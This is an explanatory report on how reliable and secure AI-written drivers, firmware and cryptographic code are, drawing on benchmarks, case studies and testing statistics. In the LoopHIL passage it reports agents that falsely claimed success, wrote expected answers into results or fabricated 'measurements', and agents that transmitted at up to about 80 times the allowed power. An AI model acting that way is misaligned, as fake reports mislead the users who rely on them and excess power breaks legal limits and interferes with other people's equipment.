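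Users can ask for secure code without any expertise. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Of the three other models they retested, two also improved by more than 15 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a similar reminder brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% when the surrounding code was safe, but only to 68% when it was not. The sentence is worth adding, though more than half of the solutions in Wu's tests still failed with it.

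### Comparison with human programmers

SecureVibeBench uses only tasks in which the original programmer introduced a vulnerability, so the human score is zero, compared with 23.8% for the agents. This doesn't make agents safer than people overall, because the benchmark leaves out cases where a person wrote sound code and an agent might not have. Asare and colleagues ran an earlier test of the same kind on Copilot, also using vulnerabilities that people had introduced in C and C++. Kadam reports that Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the corrected version, though less consistently than a human developer would.

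Chen and colleagues' second comparison avoids part of this problem by looking for new flaws. Of all the agents' solutions, 4.9% worked and avoided the original vulnerability but set off a new Semgrep alarm. Excluding alarms that the human programmer's version also set off lowers the figure to 2.6%. This slightly favours the human programmers, but the numbers are small and about half of such alarms are false.

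According to Kadam, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Shahid and colleagues report that the 47 participants worked in Python, JavaScript and C. The assistant was far weaker than current agents, so the result may no longer hold.

A fair test would have experienced kernel programmers and current agents write the same new driver, then examine both versions in the same way. None of these studies did that. Even a result favourable to the agents would answer only part of the question for a home user, because Linux's own drivers have normally also been reviewed.

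## What goes wrong in AI-written drivers and firmware?

AI-written drivers and firmware usually compile. Their remaining faults mostly depend on things a compiler cannot check, such as when a device disappears or what a single bit in a chip's controls does. In a November 2026 test on Linux drivers, about two thirds of one model's updates that compiled were sound. In a firmware test from the same month, about 80% of programs worked when the agents had only a compiler to check them. These tests cover small updates to existing drivers and short programs for small boards, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when someone asks an agent for a whole new driver, as Varankin did for his laptop's Wi-Fi.

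### What drivers and firmware have to get right

A driver has to handle the removal of its device. When someone unplugs a USB stick, the driver must free the memory it set aside for the stick, but only once the rest of the kernel has stopped using that memory. Programmers can be careless about this in an application, because the operating system takes back the application's memory when it exits, but nothing does the same for the kernel.

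Linux automates part of the work by letting a driver attach a resource to a device, so that the kernel releases the resource when that device goes away. But the programmer has to choose the right device, and the four faulty status-light drivers that Yang and colleagues describe used the wrong one. Each of these lights belongs to a chip with several functions, which Linux represents as a parent device with a child device for each function. Registering the light under the parent did no harm as long as each driver cancelled the registration itself before finishing.

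The automatic conversion in 2016, made with a tool called Coccinelle, removed the drivers' own clean-up code. After that, detaching any of the four drivers freed its record of the light but left the light registered under the parent, so any program that then used the light would cause a use-after-free. The lights worked normally until someone detached the driver, which few people do. Fixes for all four drivers arrived in 2020.

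People made this mistake without AI. An agent that copies a conversion from one driver to the next could easily repeat it, since Sun and colleagues found that agents often follow similar nearby code.

Interrupts can also cause errors. When a device needs attention, it makes the processor stop its current work and run a part of the driver called a handler. Another part of the driver may be halfway through changing a list of packets. If the handler changes the list too, the result depends on the exact timing, an error called a race condition. Programmers prevent this with locks, which let only one piece of code use the data at a time. But if the handler waits for a lock that the interrupted code holds, the interrupted code cannot resume to release it, and the processor hangs.

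Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* that language models are prone to such mistakes because the relevant code is scattered across interrupt handlers, clean-up routines that run later, and the counters that record how many users an object still has. A model that works from only part of this code can produce a patch that compiles but fails when it runs.

Many devices also use direct memory access (DMA), which means they read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. A driver sets aside memory for a network card to store incoming packets. If the driver reuses that memory before the card has finished with it, the card overwrites the new data. The driver controls the card through registers, small storage cells in the device whose bits switch functions on and off or report the device's state. A program can often address registers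 like ordinary memory, but reading one may change what the device does next.

Firmware that controls a machine often has deadlines as well. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that runs the pump filling a tank. The program must switch the pump on when the level falls below 30, switch it off above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. It must also switch the pump off if the level sensor sends no readings for more than a second. A program without that last rule appears to work until the sensor's cable comes loose while the pump is running.

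Linux drivers also have to keep up with changes to the kernel. Kharlamova and colleagues describe a small change to shared code, made while developers were preparing Linux 4.3, that altered the order of some start-up steps. An unmodified USB driver then stopped registering properly at boot. Such changes can now affect many more drivers. About 5,300 driver files use the kernel's most widely shared support library, compared with about 400 in the version that a 2006 study examined.

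Developers often replace an old function gradually. Yang and colleagues found that more than half of the function replacements they examined were spread over several releases, typically taking a year and a half to two years. In the meantime both functions work, so a driver that uses the old one still compiles, and its owner may not realise the driver needs updating.

### Updating Linux drivers

CoEvoBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether models can make these updates. It has 316 tasks from the releases between Linux 6.19 and 7.2, each based on a change that a kernel developer made to one driver. The model gets the new kernel's source code and the driver as it was before the change. It must update the driver without changing what the driver does. It cannot see the developer's version or explanation, or the changes to other drivers.

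The researchers sorted the tasks by whether the old driver still compiled with the new kernel. In 134 tasks it did not. In the other 182 it still compiled, but kernel developers had recommended a newer method or had already adopted one in several other drivers.

Yang and colleagues then measured how often each model's update compiled and how often it strictly matched the developer's. Two versions strictly match if they have the same source text or if automatic tools showed, without extra assumptions, that they do the same thing. Each model could propose up to three patches per task.

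| Model | Old driver no longer compiled (134 tasks): update compiled | Strict match | Old driver still compiled (182 tasks): update compiled | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 79.1% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.4% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.1% | 32.8% | 76.9% | 3.3% |

A model got no credit for returning a driver unchanged, even if the driver still compiled. DeepSeek returned the driver unchanged on 109 of the 182 tasks where the old driver worked with the new kernel's compiler setup, Claude on 39 and GPT on five. GPT therefore produced far more compiling updates than the others on these tasks, but no more strict matches than DeepSeek. The table does not rank the models fairly because Claude ran at high reasoning effort, GPT at low effort and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off.

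Strict matching also undercounts correct updates, since there is often more than one correct way to update a driver. Of DeepSeek's 162 patches that compiled, 59 had source identical to the developers' version. The researchers read the other 103 to see how many correct updates strict matching had missed.

| DeepSeek's compiling updates | Old driver no longer compiled | Old driver still compiled | Total |
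|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the developers' version | 53 | 6 | 59 |
| Different, but accepted on review | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Introduced a new defect | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Made only part of the change | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Missed the change entirely | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 106 | 56 | 162 |

If the identical updates count as sound, 108 of the 162 updates were sound (67%) and 27 had a new defect (17%). Updates were far more often sound when the old driver no longer compiled (92 of 106) than when it still did (16 of 56). Another 16 of those 56 updates had new defects, and the owners of those drivers would probably have done better to leave them alone until the kernel dropped the old function. The 23 updates that missed the change may do less immediate harm, but an owner could wrongly believe that the driver was up to date.

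Nobody reviewed the patches from Claude or GPT by hand. GPT's defect rate would be especially useful to know, because 140 of its driver updates compiled, and those drivers had already compiled before the updates.

Compiler messages helped DeepSeek write code that compiled but did little to make that code correct on these tasks. When it could use the messages to revise its patches, 56 of its updates to drivers that already compiled also compiled, up from 39, but strict matches rose only from five to six. Marking the places where a driver used the old function raised strict matches from six to 19. A user who cannot read the driver could not give that hint, though a kernel developer could. Running DeepSeek as an agent that could inspect and edit the files barely changed the number of strict matches.

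These results could make the models look better or worse than they are. The typical change by a developer was only eight lines, in a driver of about 1,100 lines, and writing a new driver gives a model many more chances to make mistakes. The reviewers also read the code but did not run the drivers on devices, so they may have missed defects. But DeepSeek Flash without reasoning is far from the strongest system available, and stronger models might introduce fewer defects.

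An earlier project at the same university, by Kharlamova and colleagues, offers weaker evidence. They collected 235 driver changes in a benchmark called DriveBench and built AutoDriver, a system in which a model writes a patch, compiles it and uses the errors to revise it. The success rates they report are hard to reconcile. The paper's summary gives a compilation rate of 56.4% on 55 cases, while its results section reports that DeepSeek's patches compiled in 50 of 113 cases and ChatGPT's in 25, without giving the models' versions.

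Poor patches often updated one function but not a related one, or left entries out of the tables the kernel uses to find the driver's functions. Changes that involved several files were harder. More than 60% of the single-file updates that renamed or retired a function compiled, but fewer than 40% of removals that affected several files did. The drivers that compiled also started and unloaded correctly in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's hardware. Kharlamova and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot catch faults that depend on timing or on a particular device.

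### Security flaws in firmware

There is even less evidence on how often AI-written firmware is vulnerable. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write code to read sensors and handle network messages. They ran the code in an emulator on FreeRTOS, a small operating system for devices that must meet deadlines. They looked for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for its data; race conditions; and overloads that make the device miss its deadlines.

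The researchers sent the firmware random inputs, ran static analysis and searched its logs for signs of trouble, such as the word "overflow". GPT-4 then wrote patches from the error reports. Working alone, it fixed 67.3% of the vulnerabilities the tests found. With three additional AI agents, which specialised in threats, performance and compliance with standards, the figure rose to 92.4%. The paper reports this as a 37.3% improvement relative to the starting rate, which is a rise of about 25 percentage points. The longest time a critical task took also fell, from 12.8 to 8.6 milliseconds.

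The repair rate is the number of vulnerabilities fixed divided by the number found, so a flaw that the tests missed does not lower it. Abtahi and Azim also give no counts of vulnerabilities, so readers cannot tell how often GPT-4's firmware was vulnerable before the repairs. Some repairs that depended on hardware details still needed a person.

*Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* (Dunne, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, examined C code that models wrote for networking in embedded systems. The models did poorly on tasks that required handling memory directly. Dunne lists buffer overflows, out-of-bounds writes and integer overflows among the faults in AI-written C. According to Abtahi and Azim, an earlier study by Dunne and Fischmeister found missing boundary checks and pointer errors, especially in the code that interprets incoming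 messages. That code would also process data sent by an attacker.

This seems to conflict with the comparison by Santos de Moura and colleagues, in which C programs did best on memory safety. Dunne attributes this to a lack of sufficiently realistic tasks in existing C benchmarks.

### Firmware that compiles but does not work

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written firmware works by giving eight models 598 tasks on simulated boards connected to simulated sensors, displays, motors and radios. A hidden test changed the inputs, for example by warming a temperature sensor or pressing a button, and checked how the hardware responded.

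When the agents had only a compiler, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those programs failed the hidden test. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst. Programs for Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, failed more often than those for Arduino, a hobbyist platform whose ready-made functions hide many hardware details. Two models with downloadable weights failed 73% of the Zephyr tasks.

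In one task, the program had to switch a light sensor between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light every second. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered its ultraviolet mode and its ultraviolet reading was always zero. The output looked right because zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors. The agent found the mistake only when it could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and see that the reading stayed at zero.

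Zhao and colleagues analysed 309 programs that failed at first but worked once the agent could control the simulated hardware. In a third of them, the agent had reversed a threshold or a pin's polarity, so that something switched on when it should have switched off. In another 27%, it had got a component's details wrong, such as a register address or the formula for converting a sensor's reading. None of these mistakes breaks the rules of C, and the agent would need the component's documentation or a suitable experiment to notice them.

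The overall success rate rose from 79.9% to 89.1% when the models had full control of the simulated hardware. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98.2%, so the strongest models now complete nearly all tasks of this size if they have suitable equipment.

García-Carrasco and colleagues also found large differences between models on their five control tasks, run on a simulated chip. When agents had to design their own checks and could submit only once, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, GPT-5.4 mini in eight, and the best model run on the researchers' own computer in nine. The smallest model never succeeded. With only 15 runs per model, the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers point out that an agent's own tests of the tank program could easily cover the high and low levels but leave out the range between them or the one-second limit.

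### Tests on real hardware

A simulator is useful only if real devices behave the same way. Zhao and colleagues took 60 of the AI-written programs, half of which had passed in simulation and half of which had failed, and loaded them onto physical boards. The results on the boards matched the simulation in 59 cases.

The exception was a program for an electronic compass. According to the chip's documentation, the compass does not provide a new reading until the program has read all three directions. The program read only two, so in simulation its heading froze at the first value. It worked on the real board because that board had a compatible copy of the chip that did not enforce the rule. Someone who tested the program with that copy would have concluded that it was correct, but the heading would have frozen with a chip that followed the documentation.

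Radio links are harder to get right because several devices must match in frequency, timing and message format. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four tasks with real radio equipment. The tasks ranged in difficulty from transmitting a plain signal to programming a tag that communicates by reflecting another device's signal. In the hardest task, a commercial receiver had to accept the tag's messages. A timer error of half a percent is enough to make the receiver reject them, even though the program compiles and runs without errors.

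Using ordinary coding agents with the equipment attached, the models completed 13 of 24 runs. Only Claude Opus 5.5 completed the hardest task. The models then received ready-made tools for operating and measuring the equipment, and notes by radio experts. They completed 19 of 24 runs, and five of the six models completed the hardest task. Each model tried each task only once in each condition, so individual results could be partly luck.

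Asking for a further improvement could break a working link. When Shah and colleagues also asked the agents to reduce the tag's power consumption, only one of the six models completed the hardest task with the special tools. The extra work used up time, and each change to the program could shift the tag's timing. In one run, the agent moved message preparation to DMA to save power, but the receiver stopped decoding the messages and the agent had to undo the change.

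The ordinary agents also ignored the limit on transmission power. In the simplest task they were supposed to transmit at one milliwatt, but some used up to about 80 times as much. A stronger signal can interfere with other people's equipment and may be illegal, but a user would be unlikely to notice the problem because the extra power often makes a link more reliable. The special tools prevented this by rejecting any command that exceeded the limit.

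The ordinary agents reported success in seven of the 11 runs they failed. All seven false reports came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these agents wrote the expected answer into the results or generated a "measurement" in software. The special tools reduced the number of false reports to four. Shah and colleagues discovered the false reports by independently checking the results against the hardware, which takes equipment and knowledge that most home users lack.

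None of these hardware tests checked for vulnerabilities, so a program that passed could still contain a buffer overflow. They do suggest that expert knowledge makes a large difference to whether the firmware works. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (2026), which also tested firmware on physical boards, found that models were unreliable on their own but succeeded almost every time when given short notes written by human experts. Users can benefit from such notes without understanding them, but only if an expert has already written them for that device.

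## What goes wrong in AI-written cryptographic code?

In a study from May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote more than a thousand usable Java programs, and over a third of them contained a known cryptographic mistake. A general request for secure code roughly halved that share. In another benchmark, 56% to 89% of programs had faults, depending on the model, but it tested older models and counted faults much more loosely. There appear to be no comparable figures for models released since GPT-5.5.

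The difficulty of writing cryptographic code depends on how much of the work existing code does. The easiest job is calling a sound library correctly, for instance to encrypt a file. Designing a protocol, such as one for logging in safely, is harder because the programmer has to combine encryption, random numbers and checks between two parties. Implementing a cipher or signature scheme from scratch is the hardest, and experts usually tell other programmers not to try. Someone who asks an agent for "an encrypted backup" may not know which of these jobs the agent has taken on.

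### Calling a library correctly

A cryptographic library does the mathematics but leaves several decisions to the program that calls it. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, built 48,000 pairs of programs that do the same task and differ in one such decision. These are some of the ten kinds of mistake they covered:

| Decision | Secure version | Insecure version | What the mistake allows |
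|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Random | Written into the program | Anyone with a copy of the program can decrypt the data |
| Encryption mode | CBC | ECB | Repeated blocks of data remain recognisable |
| Turning a password into a key | 100,000 rounds of computation | 100 rounds | An attacker can try passwords about 1,000 times faster |
| Hash function (computes a file's fingerprint) | SHA-256 | SHA-1 | An attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint |

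Both versions would pass a test that encrypts a file and decrypts it again. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both versions of each pair on request, so a recent model can evidently write the secure one when told exactly which decision matters. But a user without cryptographic expertise doesn't know which decisions to mention.

Repeating a nonce is one of the most damaging mistakes with AES-GCM and with ChaCha20-Poly1305, another common cipher. Suppose a phone encrypts the commands OPEN and SHUT with the same key and nonce before sending them to a smart lock, so the secret stream repeats. The table shows each letter as one byte in hexadecimal.

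| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 4F | 50 | 45 | 4E |
| Secret stream | 9A | 3C | E1 | 07 |
| OPEN, encrypted | D5 | 6C | A4 | 49 |
| SHUT | 53 | 48 | 55 | 54 |
| Secret stream (the same) | 9A | 3C | E1 | 07 |
| SHUT, encrypted | C9 | 74 | B4 | 53 |

An eavesdropper needs only the two encrypted rows to calculate their ⊕, 1C 18 10 1A, which is also the result of OPEN ⊕ SHUT. If the eavesdropper saw the door open after the first command, they can infer that it was OPEN and calculate the second: 1C 18 10 1A ⊕ 4F 50 45 4E = 53 48 55 54, which spells SHUT. The lock still decrypts both commands correctly. The tags that both ciphers attach to each message to reveal tampering also pass their check, so a functional test would not detect the problem.

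### How often models make these mistakes

Elsayed and colleagues found that a Rust program written by Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a nonce securely, encrypted a message with it, and then reused it in a later encryption call. Both calls appear to encrypt the same text, so this demonstration would reveal little, but anyone who adapted it to send different messages would expose those messages. Before asking for the code, the prompt had asked the model to name the cipher's most critical security requirement and explain how to generate nonces securely.

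Such critical flaws were rare in the study. The three models wrote 240 programs, of which 56 compiled, and the researchers' own checker flagged 32 of those, which is the study's headline figure of 57%. All 32 stopped running if a cryptographic operation failed, a medium-severity fault that lets an attacker crash the program by sending it a malformed message. That is a real problem for a router or a lock, but it doesn't reveal any secrets. Only two programs had critical flaws, and CodeQL missed both. One was the program with the repeated nonce, and the other had its encryption key written into the source code.

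Two out of 56 is 3.6%, and with so few programs the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 12%. The checker may also have missed some flaws, since it found only 14 of 18 known mistakes when the researchers tested it on an established set of examples.

The low compilation rate is weak evidence about agents, because each model had one attempt and was not given the compiler's messages. The most common reason for failure, in 41% of the programs that didn't compile, was a call to a function that does not exist. An agent would probably have repaired most of these programs, but the compiler's messages would not have helped it fix the repeated nonce.

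A Java study gives better evidence about newer models. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 12 kinds of task, such as encrypting data, storing a key or checking a website's certificate. Of the 1,080 programs it wrote, 1,019 compiled and used the required functions. The researchers checked these with an automatic tool and by hand, and found at least one of 13 known mistakes in 373 of them (36.6%). Earlier work had found mistakes in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs for the same kinds of task.

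GPT-5.5 made none of the listed mistakes in public-key encryption, digital signatures or random number generation. It did much worse at turning passwords into keys, storing keys and opening secure connections. These tasks require several correct settings that users don't mention in an ordinary request.

Adding an instruction to write secure, modern code lowered the rate by 18.9 percentage points, to about 18%. Supplying relevant extracts from manuals, sample programs and lists of mistakes worked better, and the best automatic way of choosing them lowered the rate to 5.6%. When the extracts came only from the list of mistakes, the researchers found no mistakes in 1,016 usable programs. However, the list described the same 13 mistakes they looked for, so this result is weak evidence about unlisted mistakes.

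These rates may overstate the problem for someone using an agent, because GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off and had only one attempt per program. The instructions also asked for a main function to test each program, which may have encouraged the model to put sample passwords in the code that a finished product would get from elsewhere. A programmer would know to replace them, but a user who cannot read the code might leave them in.

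The highest published fault rates come from *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 150 Python tasks released in February. Each task has three versions. One includes bad advice, such as disabling certificate checks for compatibility, another gives no security advice, and the third spells out good practice. Seven models wrote five programs for every version, and GPT-4o searched them for 58 types of fault. The table gives the share of programs with at least one fault for the newest models and for the best and worst scorers.

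| Model | No advice | Security requested | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | 51.3% | 62.9% |
| All seven models | 74.2% | 71.7% | 76.9% |

Across the three versions, the models' rates ranged from 56.0% for Qwen to 89.1% for Claude. Asking for security lowered the combined rate by only 2.5 points. Manolov and colleagues suggest that models avoid the mistake a request warns against but still make others.

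Another possible explanation is that the benchmark is insensitive. Bad advice barely changed the combined rate either, and it made GPT-5.1 Codex's programs look safer, so many of the faults the judge counted may have had little to do with the advice. The ranking is also odd, because the best score went to a small model from 2024. CIPHER doesn't test whether the programs work, so a short or broken program that gives the judge little to criticise can score well.

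The studies also differ in what they count as a fault. A program that encrypts data in CBC mode without protection against tampering would pass in the Java study but fail in CIPHER. Both choices are defensible, since CBC hides the data but lets an attacker alter it. CIPHER also counts some design choices that an attacker could not use directly, such as building in a signature algorithm that is hard to replace later.

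In a human audit of 210 responses, 87% of the findings by the judge, GPT-4o, were correct, and it caught 85% of the faults the experts identified. Its false alarms and missed faults would roughly cancel out in the total, so they don't explain the high rates by themselves. GPT-4o may also overlook the same kinds of faults as the other OpenAI models it judged. Newer models have since replaced all seven that CIPHER tested, so its figures are a poor guide to what an agent would write in December 2026.

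### Designing a protocol

A program can call every function correctly and still combine them unsafely. A login library from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is an unusually well-documented example from early 2025. The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user on another service without learning the user's password. Cloudflare says in the library's description that Claude wrote much of it and that security experts reviewed every line against the standard.

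In OAuth, the service gives the app a token, a long random string that works like a temporary password. Cloudflare's library encrypts its private data about each user and stores the encryption key in a locked form that only someone with a valid token should be able to unlock. Claude used the token's SHA-256 fingerprint as the locking key, but the library already used this fingerprint as the token's ID and stored it beside the locked key. Anyone who stole the database could have decrypted all of this data without a token.

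The fingerprint function and the encryption were both sound, and a test with a valid token would have passed. According to the project's public history, an engineer noticed the flaw and explained it to Claude. Claude then used a deliberately slow function designed for weak passwords. This would have been safe but wasteful, because tokens are already too random to guess, so the engineer asked for a faster method with a fixed key. *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, an outside review posted by itsadok (2025), concludes that someone with less experience of cryptography would probably have missed the original flaw.

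The experts missed other problems. When an app asks for access, it gives the service a web address for sending the user back with a login code. The service has to check that this address belongs to the app, or an attacker could have the code sent elsewhere. According to OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the library checked the address when the app exchanged the code for a token, but not when the app first asked for access, where the check matters much more. On services that automatically approved returning users, an attacker who lured someone to a malicious website could potentially take over that person's access.

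The library's author noted in the advisory that he had known about the requirement and thought about it a lot, but then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. GCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) describes another flaw, which let attackers make the library skip one of its additional protections. Cloudflare fixed both. Neither advisory attributes the flaw to Claude, and programmers made mistakes like these long before AI. But the case shows that an expert who directs the work and knows the rule can still fail to notice that a check is missing.

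Experts also disagreed about the repaired design. *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*, published by Ory, a competitor, called the hard-coded key a critical flaw. The outside review described it as harmless, because the key only has to make the locking key differ from the token's ID and does not need to be secret. A user without expertise could not settle the disagreement by reading the code, and an AI agent might argue convincingly for either side.

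Kenton Varda began the OAuth library project as a sceptic but was impressed by the result. In comments that Willison (2025) quotes, he says the library took a few days and estimates that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or months. He also calls it an ideal use of AI because OAuth is a well-known standard with a clear specification. An agent that designs its own protocol between a phone and a smart lock has no such specification to follow.

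### Implementing an algorithm

Implementing a standard algorithm from scratch is the hardest of these jobs, but some of its errors are easy to detect. Standard algorithms come with test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. Test vectors usually catch a wrong constant or a misplaced step, because such mistakes tend to change the output completely. They can miss rare arithmetic errors.

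Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic code for the Go programming language, found AI very useful for tracing errors of this kind. In late 2025 he was implementing ML-DSA, a new signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and his code rejected every valid signature. He describes in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* how he gave the problem to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1, which found within minutes that his code extracted the high-order part of a number twice.

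Valsorda then restored two bugs he had already fixed. In one, he had miscalculated two constants, an error that had taken him perhaps an hour or two to find. In the other, a value was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes. Claude found both, but it stopped after correcting the constants, while the tests were still failing, and Valsorda had to start a new session for the other bug.

Valsorda was much less impressed by the repairs. He called the first one mediocre, rewrote it, and said he would usually want to rewrite others too. He thought he did not need to trust the model when it was only showing him where to look, but a user who cannot write the repair has to accept the model's version. Three bugs are also a small sample, and all three had caused visible test failures, which a repeated nonce would not do. Valsorda disclosed that Anthropic had given him several months of free access but had not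 asked him to write about it.

A missing check is harder to find than a wrong calculation. Valsorda tests his tests by adding bugs to the code and seeing whether the tests fail. He points out in *Production ML-DSA Verification in 350 Lines of Python* that this doesn't work for a check he forgot to write, because there is no code to put the bug in. So he wrote a separate version in Python, added bugs to it, including some that Claude suggested, and used the improved tests on the Go version. Cloudflare's missing address check was the same kind of error. Finding one requires a person who knows what the code should check, or an independent source that specifies it.

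Other developers have tried to rely on tools instead of the model's judgement. *Krypteia 0.1*, the announcement of a Rust cryptography library written partly with Claude, explains that the developer uses test vectors and timing measurements to decide whether the code is acceptable. The developer still warns people not to use the library where they need an audited one, because no outside experts have audited it.

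### Timing leaks and the compiler

Experts write "constant-time" code, which performs the same steps and reads the same memory locations whatever the secret is, to keep keys from leaking through a timing side channel. A compiler can remove this protection without changing the program's results.

ML-KEM, also known as Kyber, is a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key. One of its functions turns each bit of a secret message into a number, 0 for a zero and 1,665 for a one. The obvious code checks whether the bit is one and picks the number accordingly, but the processor may then take slightly different times for a zero and a one.

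The authors of the standard's reference code used arithmetic instead. They made a mask by taking the negative of the bit. Computers store −1 as a row of ones, so the mask is either all zeros or all ones. They combined the mask with 1,665 by an operation called AND, which keeps a one only where both numbers have a one:

| Secret bit | Mask | Mask AND 0000011010000001 (1,665) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000000000000000 | 0000000000000000 (0) |
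| 1 | 1111111111111111 | 0000011010000001 (1,665) |

The source code does the same work in both cases, but some versions of Clang, a widely used compiler, replaced this calculation with the "if" it was written to avoid. jschanck's *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions* shows the code before and after. Both versions compute the same numbers, and compilers are normally free to choose whichever seems faster or shorter.

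A single "if" accounts for very little of the operation's running time, which is more than 100,000 processor cycles according to PQShield, the company whose researcher found the leak. Yet Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported recovering a complete key in less than ten minutes on a laptop. The demonstration attacked the smallest version of ML-KEM and ran on the same machine as the code it attacked. The leak also affected liboqs, a library that other programs use for this kind of encryption, until its developers fixed it in version 0.10.1, according to OSV's *Control-flow timing leak in Kyber reference implementation when compiled with Clang 15-18*.

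Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, found that compilers commonly introduce steps that depend on a secret key and can leak it. They compiled eight leading cryptographic libraries with many versions of two compilers, for six kinds of processor, then ran the results with different secret keys and compared every step. The compilers had introduced such leaks in several libraries, including one whose source code had been proved free of them.

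The processors common in PCs and recent phones were less affected than the others, which included the kinds of MIPS and 32-bit ARM chips found in many home routers. Schneider and colleagues did not establish which leaks an attacker could exploit. They may also have missed some leaks, because they varied only the keys and ran each program a limited number of times.

Human experts wrote all this code, so the problem is not unique to AI. No one knows how often AI-written cryptography leaks secrets through timing. CIPHER's judge can flag source code that compares two secrets and stops at the first difference, but it does not check the compiler's output. The Java and Rust studies did not measure timing. The vulnerability rates from these studies therefore leave out almost all of this risk.

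Programming languages could help by marking values as secret and forbidding operations that might reveal them. In *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705* (2026), a discussion prompted by a flaw in another implementation, Tony Arcieri pointed to a proposal that would rule out division and branching on such values. He had heard only rumours of a working prototype. Without such support, developers have to check the compiled program, and a new compiler version or a different processor can invalidate that check.

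## Can passing tests show that the code is right?

A passed test shows that a program worked in one case, and a long run of passes under realistic conditions shows that it rarely fails in ordinary use. Neither rules out the faults that matter most in low-level code, which often depend on unusual timing or input that only an attacker would send. People who cannot read code still rely heavily on tests, because they can see whether a phone connects or a file opens.

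### What a passed test establishes

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so all had to be right.

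Small chances of error also add up. If a driver has 100 functions and each is independently 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, describes an exception for functions with so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. The step in ML-KEM that turns a secret bit into 0 or 1,665 has only two possible inputs, so two tests prove that it returns the right numbers. They would still miss the timing leak in that step, because they check only the result.

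Dijkstra concluded that nobody can be convinced a large program is correct while treating it as a closed box, without looking at how it works inside. A user who cannot read the program has to treat it that way.

### How long a program must run without failing

Statistics can turn a run of passed tests into a limit on how often the program fails. Suppose each test independently has the same chance *p* of failing. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, set that chance to 5%:

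(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* passes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. After 300 successful connections in a row, a router's owner can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of connections fail.

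The same calculation works for hours of use:

| Time without a failure | With 95% confidence, failures are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 1 day | One every 8 hours |
| 30 days | One every 10 days |
| 1 year | One every 4 months |
| 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | One every billion hours |

Someone who has used an AI-written file system for a month without trouble cannot yet rule out a failure every two weeks.

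Engineers demand very low failure rates for systems such as aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A home router does not need to be that reliable, but the table shows that even modest claims of reliability take months of testing to support.

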